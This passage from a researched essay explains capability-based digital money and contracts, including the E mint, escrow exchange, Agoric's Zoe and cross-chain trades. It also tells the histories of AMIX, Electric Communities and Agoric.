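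Specifications also have to account for fake purses. The 2000 paper said that people can trust a successful deposit as much as they trust the purse that receives it. *Swapsies on the Internet* restates this as a conditional: if the receiving purse obeys the specification and reports success, the source was a valid purse too. No program can test whether the receiving purse obeys the specification, so Bob must already trust it from his earlier dealings with the issuer.

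Bob can also cheat Alice by giving her a fake purse. If she calls its `deposit` with her main purse as the source, she gives Bob's code a reference to her main purse, and that code can take all her money, even if the amount she entered was zero. The specification cannot prevent this, but it limits the damage. An object can affect a purse's balance only if it can reach that purse, and a valid purse's operations never give anyone access to a purse they could not already reach.

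The paper's sample mint has a bug, which shows how easily such code goes wrong. The specification allows a deposit of everything in the source purse, but the sample accepts a deposit only if the source holds more than the amount. Alice therefore could not pay Bob 10 dollars from a payment purse holding exactly 10. The paper's 16-page manual proof covers the escrow exchange but not the mint. *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World* later supplied a formal logic for such arguments, again using escrow as its example.

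### What the proofs cover

*Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank account with a password that anyone must supply to transfer money out. The paper proves that the account's balance can never fall unless some object outside the bank already has access to the password. Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof, checked the result.

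This rules out thefts that take several steps. In one faulty version of the account, anyone can set a new password. A thief sets it to 42 and then uses that password to make a transfer. The transfer operation meets its own specification, and the theft succeeds only because of the operation that sets the password.

A claim about all outside code covers infinitely many programs. Mackay and colleagues used encapsulation to make such a claim manageable. Outside code can affect the account only by calling its operations, so they worked out what each operation could do in a single call and then combined the results to cover any sequence of calls. However, their method did not allow the bank to call untrusted code, which the E mint does when it requests an unknown object's sealed box.

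*Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. In its example, a shop calls an unknown buyer's `pay` operation, passing it the shop's account, and then checks whether the balance has risen by the price. The buyer's code could do anything during the call, including calling back into the shop, but withdrawals need a separate key. The paper shows that if the buyer has no way to reach the key before the call, the shop's balance cannot fall during it. This argument requires that accounts never leak their keys and that no balance falls unless outside code can reach the key. A Coq proof confirms both properties.

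These results are still some way from a proof of the 20-line mint. Anyone with a reference to one of these accounts can deposit money but needs a password or key to withdraw it, whereas a reference to a purse is enough for both. The theorems establish who can lower a balance, but not that the total supply stays constant. Neither sample account checks that the payer has enough money. Both proofs use small languages that run one step at a time and mark data as private, while the JavaScript mint hides its data inside functions. Drossopoulou and colleagues leave that style of code to future work, but they credit earlier research by Swasey and colleagues with a proof of the sealer and unsealer pattern, which the E mint relies on.

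Other recent research concerns processors that enforce capabilities in hardware. *Cerisier* (2026) adds attestation to a machine-checked logic for programs that mix trusted and hostile code on such a processor. Attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what code it is running. That might eventually let Bob check that the issuer runs the 20 lines, although he would still have to trust whoever controls `mint`. *Griotte* (2026) covers verified compartments built from capabilities, which could protect a mint from other software on the same machine.

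### A bank made of pebbles

The 2013 `deposit` lowers the source's balance with a direct call, which works only if both purses are in the same vat. Capability programmers often cited the mint as evidence that a language needs such direct, or synchronous, calls as well as queued messages. Jessica Tallon designed a bank without synchronous calls soon after joining the Spritely Institute, which develops the capability programming system Goblins. In a foreword to Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment*, her colleague Christine Lemmer-Webber writes that the design refuted the claim.

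Tallon's coins are called pebbles. A pebble is an object that does nothing useful, and programs only need to be able to tell one pebble from another. The mint keeps a list of valid pebbles and offers a secret operation for making them and a public one for exchanging them. To exchange a pebble, the mint checks that it is on the list, creates a new pebble, and puts the new one on the list in place of the old one. Exchanges therefore leave the number of valid pebbles unchanged.

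In Tallon's example, a customer buys two coffees by sending 6 pebbles to the shop, which exchanges them at the mint for 6 new ones. The old references are then worthless, as with the exchanged concert ticket. Tallon deliberately left out any way to check a pebble without exchanging it, because a shop could then find a pebble valid and pour the coffee, and the customer could still spend the pebble elsewhere before the shop exchanged it.

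All the messages in this design can wait in queues, so the customer, the shop and the mint can be on different continents. If a service stores and forwards the messages, the three don't need to be online at the same time. Tallon has therefore shown that a bank doesn't need direct calls between purses. The pebble bank still needs an indivisible step, but reduces it to a change in a single list. The mint must check a pebble and replace it within one turn. If it could start on another message between those two actions, a customer could exchange the same pebble twice.

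The simpler step makes larger payments more awkward. Bob's deposit of 10 dollars succeeds or fails as a whole, but the coffee shop must exchange 6 pebbles one at a time. If the customer has already spent one of them, the shop has 5 good pebbles and must decide whether to give them back. Tallon suggests letting pebbles have different values and adding an operation that splits one pebble into two. A customer could then split off a pebble worth 6, and the shop would need only one exchange.

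## How can two parties trade without trusting each other?

Alice takes a risk when she pays Bob before he delivers, and having Bob deliver first would only move the risk to him. In an escrow exchange, a third party holds both sides' assets and completes both transfers or neither. The 2013 paper that rewrote the mint in JavaScript also includes an escrow exchange, which adds 22 lines.

### Ten dollars for seven shares

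In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice wants to buy 7 of Bob's shares for 10 dollars. The trade involves five parties: Alice, Bob, an issuer for the dollars, an issuer for the shares, and an escrow agent. Each issuer runs its own copy of the mint. As before, Alice and Bob trust the issuers but not each other. They must also trust the agent with whatever they are trading. The issuers and the agent need no prior knowledge of one another.

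Alice sends the agent four things:

- a new purse holding 10 dollars
- an empty purse to receive the shares
- the number of shares she requires, which is 7
- a promise that she can use to cancel the trade

Bob sends a purse holding 7 shares, an empty purse for dollars, the number of dollars he requires (10), and his own cancellation promise. The agent transfers the amount each recipient requires. If Bob asked for 11 dollars, the trade would fail, because Alice's purse holds only 10. If he asked for 9, one dollar would stay in her purse. Alice can therefore limit her risk by choosing how much to put in the purse.

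In phase 1, the agent makes an escrow purse at each issuer and moves Alice's dollars into one and Bob's shares into the other. Only the agent has references to these purses, so neither trader can take anything out. The agent then makes a single decision, and in phase 2 it either delivers both assets or returns both.

| Stage | Alice's dollars | Dollars in escrow | Bob's dollars | Bob's shares | Shares in escrow | Alice's shares |
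|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| After phase 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| After phase 2, if the trade succeeds | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| After phase 2, if the trade fails | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Database programmers call this pattern two-phase commit. The agent's decision is a promise, which can resolve only once, so the same decision applies to both the dollars and the shares. They can still arrive at different times because the two issuers use separate machines. If the stock issuer's machine is down, Bob may have his money while Alice is still waiting for her shares. Miller and colleagues say only that the assets will arrive "promptly", by which they mean once the machines are running and can reach each other.

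### When a trade fails

If Bob's purse holds only 5 shares, the stock issuer refuses the deposit, and the agent abandons the trade and returns Alice's 10 dollars. Alice is worse off if the stock issuer never replies, because the agent then receives no refusal to trigger the refund and could hold her money indefinitely. Each trader therefore has a way to cancel.

The agent sets up a race between three promises. One succeeds if both deposits into escrow succeed, and fails if either fails. The other two are the traders' cancellations. The first promise to resolve decides whether the trade goes ahead. If Alice cancels just as the last deposit goes through, she may be too late to stop the trade, but she will still end up with either the shares or her money.

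Whoever controls a promise can either fulfil it, which signals success, or reject it, which signals failure. If the agent entered Alice's cancellation promise directly in the race, she could fulfil it and the agent would go ahead with the trade. If Bob's shares were already in escrow and Alice's dollars were not, she would get the shares without paying. The code therefore passes each cancellation promise through a small function, `failOnly`, which turns either result into a failure, so a trader can stop the trade but cannot force it through.

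### Fake purses

The agent needs an escrow purse at the money issuer, but it has never dealt with that issuer. It could use Alice's purse to create one, but if Alice's purse were fake, the new purse could also be fake and report a successful deposit without moving any money. Alice would then get the shares for free. If the agent used Bob's purse instead, Bob could use a fake purse to steal Alice's dollars during phase 1.

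To solve this, the agent gets the `makePurse` functions from both purses and continues only if they are the same object. The 20-line mint gives all purses of one currency the same function so that the agent can compare them. This check doesn't show whether the dollars are worth anything, but the agent only needs a purse that both Alice and Bob accept.

Miller and colleagues consider what happens if Alice or Bob cheats, assuming that the issuers and the agent run the code honestly. They note that a full analysis would cover every combination of honest and dishonest parties. Drossopoulou and colleagues do part of this analysis in *Swapsies on the Internet*, for a simpler escrow with no cancellation and no lost messages.

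The escrow agent tests purses by depositing zero dollars. It gets an escrow purse from the seller's purse and tries to deposit zero dollars from it into the buyer's purse. If the buyer's purse is real and the escrow purse is fake, the deposit fails, and the agent stops before giving the fake a reference to the buyer's purse. If the deposit succeeds, the agent tries one in the opposite direction. If both deposits succeed, the purses are either both real or both fake.

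Drossopoulou and colleagues had expected to show that a successful trade proves the participants trustworthy and exposes them to no risk. They found, to their surprise, that no escrow can guarantee either of these things. There are four possible outcomes:

- The escrow reports success and all the purses are real. The swap has taken place, and no other purse has changed.
- The escrow reports failure and all the purses are real. Nothing has changed. Somebody had too little money or too few goods, or the currencies did not match.
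- The escrow reports failure and some purse is fake. No real purse has changed unless a fake one could already reach it.
- The escrow reports success and some purse is fake. Both money purses must then be fake, or both goods purses, or all four.

The agent cannot detect the last case, because each fake purse confirms the other as real. But if both of Alice's purses are real, Bob cannot pass off a fake as real. A report of success then means the swap took place, and a report of failure means it did not and her purses are at no more risk than before.

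Alice loses this protection if she has chosen a dishonest issuer. Her purse and Bob's both come from that issuer, so each passes the other's test no matter how the issuer behaves. An escrow agent can protect traders from each other, but it can't independently judge the assets they bring.

### Running a contract that both sides chose

Alice and Bob might find an agent that specialises in swaps, since swaps are common, but they are much less likely to find one that already runs a contract they have negotiated themselves. Miller and colleagues propose a contract host, a trusted machine or service that runs contract code for parties who distrust each other. Alice and Bob must agree on the issuers, the source code, who takes which side, and the host. The host doesn't need any information about the contract in advance.

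Setting one up takes four steps:

1. Bob sends the source code to the host. The host loads the code with access to little more than a library for handling promises, so the code cannot interfere with other contracts. It gives Bob a token for each side.
2. Bob sends Alice an invitation, which contains her token, the source code, the side she is to take, and the host to use.
3. If Alice accepts, she sends the host her token, the code and side she expects, and her terms, such as her purses and the number of shares she requires.
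4. The host compares her copy of the code with its own and checks the side. If both match, it cancels the token and keeps her terms until Bob's arrive. Then it runs the contract.

The comparison matters because Alice got the token from Bob. The host may be running hundreds of contracts, and Bob could have sent her a token for a different one. She relies on the host to tell her if he did. Bob could also use her token before she does, but the host would then refuse her and she would lose nothing. If Bob never sends his terms, the contract does not start, and Alice's 10 dollars stay in a purse she can empty.

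The host can confirm that it is running the code Alice read, but not that the code is fair or free of bugs. If she misses a flaw, she may give her purse to a program that keeps the money.

### A right to buy that its holder can sell

In *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, the 2000 paper that introduced the mint, Miller, Morningstar and Frantz demonstrated a more elaborate contract, a covered call option among five mutually suspicious parties. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, before a deadline. The option is "covered" if the seller has already set the asset aside, which in the software versions means putting it in escrow.

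In *Trains, Hotels, and Async* (2019), a set of slides for a talk, Agoric chief executive Dean Tribble shows how to build such an option from an escrow exchange. The seller puts the asset into one side of the exchange, and a deadline replaces the seller's power to cancel. The other side stays open, and the right to take it is the option. The holder can exercise the option or, as with the concert ticket, exchange it for a new, exclusive reference, so the option can be traded like any other asset.

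Agoric's *Covered Call Contract* gives an example with made-up currencies. Alice puts 3 moola in escrow and sets a strike price of 7 simoleans. She receives an invitation, which is the option, and sends it to Bob. Bob does not want moola, so he offers the invitation in an ordinary swap for 1 buck. Dave buys it, pays the 7 simoleans before the deadline, and receives the 3 moola. If nobody had exercised the option in time, Alice would have got her moola back.

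Before he buys the invitation, Dave can inspect it to see the deadline, the clock that measures it, the strike price and the assets in escrow. He must still check that the swap exchanges the right assets, and Agoric's sample code gets this check wrong. It tests whether the swap trades moola for simoleans, but Dave is buying an invitation with bucks, so the code would reject the trade it is meant to approve.

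The covered call is more like a legal contract than handing over a plain reference is, because it commits Alice to a sale that may happen weeks later. It does so by taking the moola from her at the start, so she can commit only assets she already has and cannot use them in the meantime.

### A refund guarantee for any contract

In the 2013 design, the contract code handles the traders' purses, so every new contract could lose them. Zoe, Agoric's framework for smart contracts, holds the assets for every contract and lets each contract decide only who should get them, according to *Offer Safety*, a company blog post (Sills, 2019). Programmers can then focus their checking on one piece of reusable code. Van Cutsem treats Zoe as the latest stage of the work that began with the 2000 paper and continued with the 2013 exchange.

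A trade on Zoe begins with a proposal that states what a party will give and what they want. According to Agoric's *Zoe Overview*, Zoe then puts the party's assets in escrow and passes the proposal to the contract, which receives information about the assets but never the assets themselves. To reallocate the assets, the contract sends Zoe a request, which Zoe checks before carrying it out.

Agoric's documentation page *Offer Safety* sets out the rule for this check. If a party gives *g* and wants *w*, Zoe accepts a payout *p* only if *p* includes at least *w* or at least *g*. The reallocation must satisfy this condition for every party and leave the total supply of each asset unchanged. For example, if someone offers 100 dollars for a concert ticket, the contract may give them the ticket, return the 100 dollars, or do both, but it may not give them 99 dollars and no ticket.

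Every proposal also states when its owner may leave, so that a refund cannot be delayed forever. Agoric's *How Zoe ensures you won't leave empty handed* says a party can reserve the right to leave at any time, agree to stay until a deadline, or give up the right to leave. The covered call requires a deadline because an option would be worthless if the seller could withdraw the asset at will. Requests to leave go directly to Zoe, so the contract cannot block them. If someone withdraws a bid just as an auction closes, they receive either their refund or whatever they won.

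Zoe is also designed to pay everyone if a contract crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, but Agoric had not yet added this feature to its test network when it published the post. The feature would not help someone who gives up the right to leave and then joins a contract that keeps running normally but never reaches a decision.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Zoe's rule compares the payout with what the party asked for, not with what the assets are worth. If Alice offers 100 dollars for a ticket that others are selling for 60, Zoe will let the contract take all 100. A party who states no wants has no protection, because any payout, including nothing, satisfies the rule.

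Sills acknowledges that a contract can follow the rule and still produce the wrong result, as when a second-price auction picks the wrong winner. In such an auction, the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids are $100 and $80 and the seller will accept $50. The contract could sell to the lower bidder, or charge the higher bidder the full $100. Zoe would allow either outcome, because everyone would get what they asked for or a refund.

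The guarantee also depends on the issuers being honest. According to Agoric's *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers*, it means nothing for an asset whose issuer is dishonest, but people who trade only in honest issuers' assets stay protected even if others in the same contract trade in dishonest issuers' assets. When the page was written, Agoric had not worked out exactly what Zoe guaranteed for an offer that mixed the two kinds of asset.

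The same page lists what a buyer named Fred relies on when he buys a covered call. He pays for the option on one copy of Zoe, and the option itself is on another. He needs both copies to work correctly, along with the issuers of the asset, the money he pays for the option and the money for the strike price. If these run on different blockchains, he depends on each blockchain too. He also needs to understand the swap and the option correctly. If he misunderstands them but everything else works, he may waste the price of the option, but Zoe ensures that when he tries to exercise it, he won't lose the strike price unless he gets the asset.

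### Trades across separate machines

The escrow exchange works across machines, but it needs an agent that both traders trust and can reach. Tribble's slides describe a harder case, which he credits to the researcher Andrew Miller. A traveller wants both a train ticket and a hotel room, or neither, but the railway and the hotel keep their records on different blockchains. A database programmer would want to make the two purchases atomic, so that they take effect together or not at all.

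Tribble argues that this is hard when the machines belong to different parties, and probably infeasible when some of the parties may be malicious. Even to transfer one dollar between them, two banks would have to lock both accounts, update both balances and coordinate the final step. Whichever bank acted last would have a free option, because it could wait to see how things turned out before deciding whether to go ahead.

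Research on blockchains supports a more qualified version of this argument. In *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*, Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) agree that nobody can enforce atomicity, meaning that a trade happens completely or not at all, when parties may break the rules. A party might, for example, pay out its own money and fail to collect what it is owed. They replace atomicity with the weaker requirement that anyone who follows the protocol ends up no worse off. The protocol also may not hold that party's assets in escrow forever.

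In one example, Alice buys two theatre tickets from Bob for 100 coins and sells them to Carol for 101. The tickets are on one blockchain and the coins on another, with an escrow program on each. Each program releases its asset if it receives votes from all three parties in time, and otherwise returns it.

The deadlines are hard to set. Alice could vote on the coin blockchain at the last moment, which would release Carol's coins before Carol had time to copy the vote to the ticket blockchain. Protecting Carol requires the ticket deadline to be later than the coin deadline, but protecting Bob from the same trick in reverse requires the opposite.

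Herlihy and colleagues avoid the contradiction by allowing more time for votes that more parties have forwarded. Let Δ be the longest time anyone needs to notice a change on one blockchain and react on the other. A vote must arrive within Δ of the start if it comes directly from the voter, within 2Δ if one other party has forwarded it, and so on. Anyone who sees a valid vote on one blockchain therefore always has time to copy it to the other. With three parties and a Δ of six hours, a failed deal could tie up everyone's assets for 18 hours.

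This protocol needs no shared agent, but it fails if messages take longer than Δ. An attacker who kept Alice and Carol offline for long enough could leave Bob with both the coins and the tickets. Herlihy and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which all the parties vote on one shared blockchain, which records the order of the votes. The deal goes ahead if everyone votes for it before anyone votes against. They also sketch a proof that any protocol that tolerates unpredictable delays needs such a shared record. If one machine could decide that the deal succeeds and another that it fails, nobody could tell which decision came first.

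The 2013 escrow agent is such a shared place, since it makes the decision on one machine. Tribble's solution to the train-and-hotel problem also puts the decision in one place, but the traveller makes it. The traveller asks the railway and the hotel for covered calls at the same time. Once both have arrived, the traveller decides whether to go and exercises both options or neither. A flexible traveller can collect options on several hotels or dates, use the best combination and release the others.

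This avoids a joint transaction between the railway and the hotel, but it does not fully guarantee that the traveller gets both the ticket and the room or neither. If the network fails after the traveller has bought the ticket, the hotel option may expire before the payment arrives. Longer deadlines make this less likely, but they keep rooms and seats off the market for longer.

Somebody has to bear that cost. The same problem affects atomic swaps, in which two people exchange coins on different blockchains and get their own coins back if the swap fails. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) explains that one party can walk away and leave the other's coins locked up for a long time. The paper proposes that the party who walks away pay the other a premium, often about 2%. Adding a premium is awkward because it needs protection too, so the protocol has to place one conditional payment inside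 another. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) describes other remedies, such as splitting a swap into many tiny ones or openly selling the option to walk away for a nonrefundable fee. The paper adds a way for the holder to transfer that option to somebody else. People can then price and sell the right to walk away, which brings atomic swaps close to the covered call.

Other proposals try to bring the assets together. Ethereum's developers discussed several when they planned to divide the blockchain into shards, parts that process transactions separately. One was to lock the railway's and the hotel's programs during a booking, but a participant in the discussion *Cross Shard Locking Scheme* objected that a single customer could then stop everyone else from booking. *Cross-shard contract yanking* suggests moving one program to the other's shard, completing the trade there, and sending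 the program back. Moving the whole booking system would still inconvenience other customers, so this works best if each room or seat is a separate program.

More recent work concerns rollups, networks that process transactions separately and rely on Ethereum to secure the results. *Synchronous Composability vs. Intents* describes a single transaction that borrows money on one rollup, trades on another and repays the loan on the first, where either every step succeeds or none does. This requires software that coordinates the rollups. *Rollups broke Ethereum, but we can fix it. Introducing the EEZ* (Baylina, Ernst and Antuña Díez, March 2026) presents such a system, the Ethereum Economic Zone. It relies on cryptographic proofs that computers can produce fast enough for programs on different networks to interact as if they were on one blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation is helping to fund it,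 according to The Defiant's *Gnosis and Zisk Unveil 'Ethereum Economic Zone' Framework*.

If the system works as its designers intend, Tribble's objection will no longer apply to trades between the participating networks. This would fit the argument by Herlihy and colleagues, because those networks share Ethereum as a common record. A railway and a hotel that keep records on unconnected machines would still need an escrow agent, a set of deadlines or a pair of options.

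## What became of the companies that tried it?

Chip Morningstar, who co-wrote the 2000 paper on the mint, worked at three companies that tried to sell software for dealings between strangers. He led the engineers at the American Information Exchange (AMIX), an online market that opened to the public in 1992. He then co-founded Electric Communities, where E began, and later joined Agoric. AMIX and Electric Communities no longer exist. Agoric still exists, but it has closed its dollar currency and stopped trying to attract outside developers. Morningstar is the only witness to much of what happened inside the first two companies.

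### A market for advice

The economist Phil Salin conceived AMIX. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chip Morningstar* (2019), Morningstar recalls that Salin had worked out how cheap telecommunications should change the economy, then looked at online services such as CompuServe and found nothing like the markets he expected. Those services sold information to their customers, but Salin wanted customers to sell one another things such as market studies, software and small consulting jobs.

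CBR's *Autodesk buys American Information Exchange stake* (1988) reported that Autodesk, which made computer-aided design software, bought a majority stake in the American Information Exchange (AMIX) in June 1988. Fifteen months later John Walker, one of Autodesk's founders, defended the investment in *Understanding AMIX* (1989) to colleagues who had begun to doubt it. He admitted that the software was late but thought the delays no worse than those of Autodesk's own products. He had no evidence of demand, but argued that the market for fast plain-paper copying had also been effectively zero before anyone knew it was possible. He wrote that finishing the software would only give AMIX a chance, and that it could still fail in its marketing or "just because the time is not right".

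Information is awkward to sell because someone who reads a market study before paying for it already has what it contains. According to *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (Morningstar, 2020), AMIX could instead show buyers a seller's history, including earlier buyers' reviews and how often the seller's deals had ended in disputes.

The contracts divided the work between software and people. Morningstar illustrates this with a customer who hires a writer for a 500-dollar blog post, due by the end of the month. When the two agree, the system moves half the fee from the customer's account to the writer's. When the writer sends the post, the system can check that something has arrived on time and, if so, release the other half, but it cannot check whether the post is what the customer asked for.

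The parties therefore usually agreed in advance what would happen if the customer was dissatisfied with the work. The customer might owe only part of the fee or be entitled to a fixed number of revisions. If they still disagreed, the system could send an independent arbitrator the whole history of the deal in a standard form, including the negotiation, the terms and the delivered work, which made arbitration cheaper. Autodesk's *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992), which reprints the press releases of the time, confirms that AMIX offered binding arbitration but does not report how many people used the market or how many deals went to an arbitrator.

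The escrow exchange has no such judge. It can count seven shares, but it can't decide whether a blog post is any good.

AMIX's customers had to trust the company to run a secure central service, much as eBay's customers later had to trust eBay. Their software connected to AMIX's server, which mediated every deal, and the company handled the accounts and billing. Morningstar learned about capabilities in those years because Autodesk also funded Xanadu, the hypertext project where Mark Miller and Dean Tribble worked, and the two companies shared offices in Palo Alto. But by his account on Habitat Chronicles, the ideas went into the design of his next project.

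On 20 August 1992 Autodesk announced that it was giving up both companies. Its new management team under Carol Bartz wanted to concentrate on design software, and Bartz said AMIX "simply doesn't fit". Autodesk returned its shares and gave 30 days' notice. AMIX had only recently opened its first marketplace to the public and was looking for new investors. Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that AMIX ended just before the web took off, and declined to discuss what had happened at Autodesk.

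AMIX spent about four years in development and then had very little time to find out whether it could attract enough buyers and sellers. The documented cause of its trouble is that its funder changed strategy. Morningstar calls AMIX possibly the first smart-contract system ever built and one of the influences on Nick Szabo. He wrote this on Agoric's website while working for Agoric, which had an interest in showing that its ideas had a long history.

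### Strangers' objects in a shared world

Morningstar and Randy Farmer were known for Habitat, an online world they built at Lucasfilm in the 1980s for the Commodore 64 home computer. By 1993 they and Douglas Crockford were consulting as Electric Communities. Their biggest client, Fujitsu, had licensed Habitat for Japan and wanted to bring it back to the United States. Fujitsu paid them to spend half their time on that and half designing something more advanced.

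They disliked that everything in Habitat ran on one central server and that users could not add new kinds of objects. In the successor they planned, different people would run different parts of the world on their own machines, and anyone could create new things for it. The design drew heavily on what Miller and Tribble had taught them about capabilities, and Habitat Chronicles records that their first choice of programming language was Tribble's Joule.

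Such a virtual world has to run code written by strangers. Suppose a visitor brings an incontinent virtual puppy into someone else's house. The host's computer may have to run the puppy's program, which could damage the room or carry a virus. *Living Worlds Considered Harmful* (Crockford 1997) took this example from a rival group's proposed standard for virtual worlds, which had mentioned the problem without solving it.

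Java, the obvious language for downloaded programs, did not solve the problem either. Most systems at the time barred downloaded Java code from local files altogether, so it could not work with other software on the user's machine. Crockford also rejected signed code, because a signature can identify who wrote the puppy but does not limit what the puppy does. With capabilities, the host could give the puppy a reference to a patch of floor and to nothing else in the house. Crockford doubted that anyone could add credible security to a shared world later, and he thought commerce between users was impossible without it. He was attacking a competitor, but he was right that a world anyone can extend must contain strangers' code.

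Electric Communities became a company around 1995, when venture capitalists offered to fund the idea. By 1997 its programmers had created the E programming language. Morningstar remembers the engineers as the best group he ever worked with, and the plan as far too ambitious. The project manager, Marc Stiegler, coloured tasks on his planning chart by status, and for this project he had to add purple for tasks that would require "somebody's PhD thesis". Several purple tasks were on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project can finish.

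Morningstar said in the Computer History Museum interview that the company never quite finished the decentralised world, though he thinks another couple of years might have been enough. He also concedes that much of the technology behind virtual worlds interests its builders more than its users.

The products that did reach the public were simpler. WorldsAway, Fujitsu's new American version of Habitat, ran on the CompuServe network. Electric Communities acquired The Palace, a two-dimensional chat system that had started as a research project at Time Warner. Morningstar says that one of Electric Communities' investors was trying to raise a new fund and arranged for the company to absorb some of the investor's failing companies, so that the investor would not have to explain their collapse.

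Crockford had named WorldsAway and The Palace as the most successful social worlds of their kind. When Morningstar checked the security of The Palace's server after the purchase, he found the code terrible. People had evidently been willing to spend time in a poorly coded world while the safer one was still being planned. But they were mostly there to chat, and might have wanted more protection if they had been buying and selling.

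The company, by then renamed Communities.com, failed in the dot-com crash. Its chief executive, Larry Samuels, had raised most of the money on the strength of his record at Creative Labs, a maker of computer sound cards. He burned out around 1999 or 2000, and a marketing executive took over. The company received another $10 or 11 million, grew to a peak of 195 employees and spent the money in about a year. On 5 March 2001 it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which means liquidation.

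Morningstar blames management. He says that, in hindsight, the company should have dismissed 80 percent of the staff as soon as the money arrived and let the core engineers work for two more years. He adds that the engineers might have just enjoyed themselves and ended up with the same result. No other participant's account is available for comparison, and as an engineer he has reason to blame the marketing department.

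E outlived the company because it was open source. The company failed as an investment, but its investors had paid for several years of work that anyone could now use for free.

### Agoric's currency and its successor

Agoric, with Tribble as chief executive, applied these ideas on a blockchain so that traders would not have to rely on one company's server. Digital Money Box's *Agoric mainnet now live with 100+ validators to build JavaScript smart contracts* reports that the public network opened after a private sale of tokens, with more than 100 validators, who operate the network's computers. Programmers could write contracts for it in JavaScript, with Zoe holding the traders' assets.

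One prominent application was Inter Protocol, which issued a stablecoin called IST, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. People could create IST by locking up other tokens as collateral in a "vault", and got the collateral back when they repaid the IST. The network also charged some of its fees in IST.

In spring 2025 the DCF, the foundation that maintained Inter Protocol, suggested closing it. Agoric's *The Future of Inter Protocol*, a discussion on the project's forum, attributes this to high running costs, falling interest in decentralised stablecoins and difficulty getting people to use IST in the Cosmos group of blockchains, to which Agoric belongs. When a participant asked whether the original thinking had been flawed, a project insider replied "Maybe" and added that it was "almost certainly" premature.

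Agoric's *Sunset Inter Protocol and Begin Wind-Down Process* set out the timetable. Voting was due to end on 29 April 2025, and the proposal passed. Under its terms, nobody could create new IST after that. From late May, the collateral requirement would rise every week until the last vault closed, and the system would shut down on 30 June.

Nobody in either discussion mentioned a theft or a security fault, though some users suspected that the organisers were hiding the real reasons for the decision. One participant guessed that American regulation had forced it, then withdrew the claim for lack of evidence. Another said that IST had attracted him to Agoric, and that he used it in turning real estate into tokens. A third complained that the only collateral he could use was too volatile to risk. The organisers answered that they had asked in February which assets to add next and had received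 no comments.

The network also lacked applications. A blockchain for contracts becomes more useful as more developers build on it, and developers prefer to build where users already are. In a 2025 Agoric discussion about paying fees in BLD, the network's other token, one participant wrote that nobody had been choosing to pay fees in IST, and that only applications with real users would help. Another wanted developers to be able to deploy contracts without permission. A member of the team replied that Agoric was "not expecting developers to come and build" at that time and would make its own product instead.

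*The Agoric Road Ahead* (Mihailescu, 2025) introduced that product, Ymax, in September 2025. Ymax lets stablecoin holders spread their coins across yield-paying services on several blockchains with a single signature. To launch it, the company asked the network's voters for a "contract control object" (Agoric, *Ymax Portfolio Contract Beta Deployment*). Whoever controls this object can install and upgrade the Ymax contracts.

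This is a capability in live use, and the public vote made its transfer unusually visible. But the transfer gave one company the power to change the contracts. Ymax's users must trust Agoric not to install worse code, just as Alice and Bob had to trust the issuer not to replace the 20 lines of the mint. That may be sensible for a product still in testing, but it falls well short of a market in which nobody needs to trust the operator.

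A private test followed in November 2025, as Agoric's *Ymax Private Beta* (2025) announced, and Ymax (2026) opened early access on 18 February 2026. Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (2026) reported that customers had deployed more than $16 million by 17 August. The post names three firms that had each put in at least $1 million, including one that was already an investor in Agoric. The total is Agoric's own figure, and the post says such totals are the easiest number in crypto to manufacture. It does not give the number of customers or what they pay. Ymax was still in early access, and Agoric was presenting it as a foundation for finance run by AI agents.

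The underlying network still runs, with a small audience. An Agoric forum index from June 2026 lists a thread on a late May software upgrade with 49 views and no replies. It also lists a proposal from the previous year to limit the network to 75 validators, fewer than it had at launch.

### How much of this was about security?

No participant blames an attack for the end of a company or product. That is weak evidence that capabilities work, because none of the three ventures tested them hard. AMIX did not rely on them. Electric Communities never filled its decentralised world with strangers who had something to steal. Agoric ran contracts that held real money, but its network was little used, which gave thieves less reason to look for a flaw.

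A security model can also fail because it takes too much work to build, and Electric Communities is the most troubling case. Its purple boxes came from trying to let strangers run parts of one world and add their own code to it, which was what the capabilities were for. Competitors who accepted a central server had far less to invent. Electric Communities ran out of time on problems that its customers had not asked it to solve. Morningstar doesn't say which of the purple boxes concerned security, so his account doesn't show how much of the work came from capabilities and how much from decentralisation in general.

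AMIX is the best example of bad timing. Within a few years of its closure, user-to-user trade online became an enormous business, and Morningstar points to eBay, Etsy and Patreon as later services based on a similar idea. Their success shows that Salin was right about the market, but it doesn't support the case for capabilities, because such companies, like AMIX, act as intermediaries that both sides have to trust.

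Agoric's difficulties look ordinary for a blockchain. Blast, a network built on Ethereum without object capabilities, once held more than 2 billion dollars of users' assets. Its monthly revenue had fallen below 2,000 dollars by the time its owners decided to close it (White, *Blur shuts down its Blast blockchain*). The company behind the Pudgy Penguins collectibles is closing its network, Abstract, after spending tens of millions of dollars on it (Lyon, 2026, *Pudgy Penguins parent firm shuts down its own blockchain*). If networks with conventional security also close because they cost more than they earn, the same trouble at Agoric is poor evidence against its security model.

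Morningstar told the Computer History Museum that in the 2000s he built a virtual currency system for games at Yahoo, designed so that no transfer could create or destroy money. Yahoo never used it because its lawyers could not work out how to report the sales under American accounting rules. The company left that business to bolder competitors such as Zynga.

Three cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent because many of the same people were involved. Morningstar jokes about a "permanent floating startup", in which the same group of friends regroups in one venture after another. The companies' tendency to work on problems years ahead of the market could come from this group's tastes as easily as from capabilities. Members of the group are also the main sources, and people who have worked on an idea for decades are more likely to say it came too early than that it was wrong.

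The record is evidence against the hope that stronger security would by itself bring in customers. Chat users put up with The Palace's code, and IST's guarantees did not make it popular. None of these companies ever had a market busy enough to test whether capabilities would protect it from determined thieves.

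## Would capabilities have prevented the failures of blockchain contracts?

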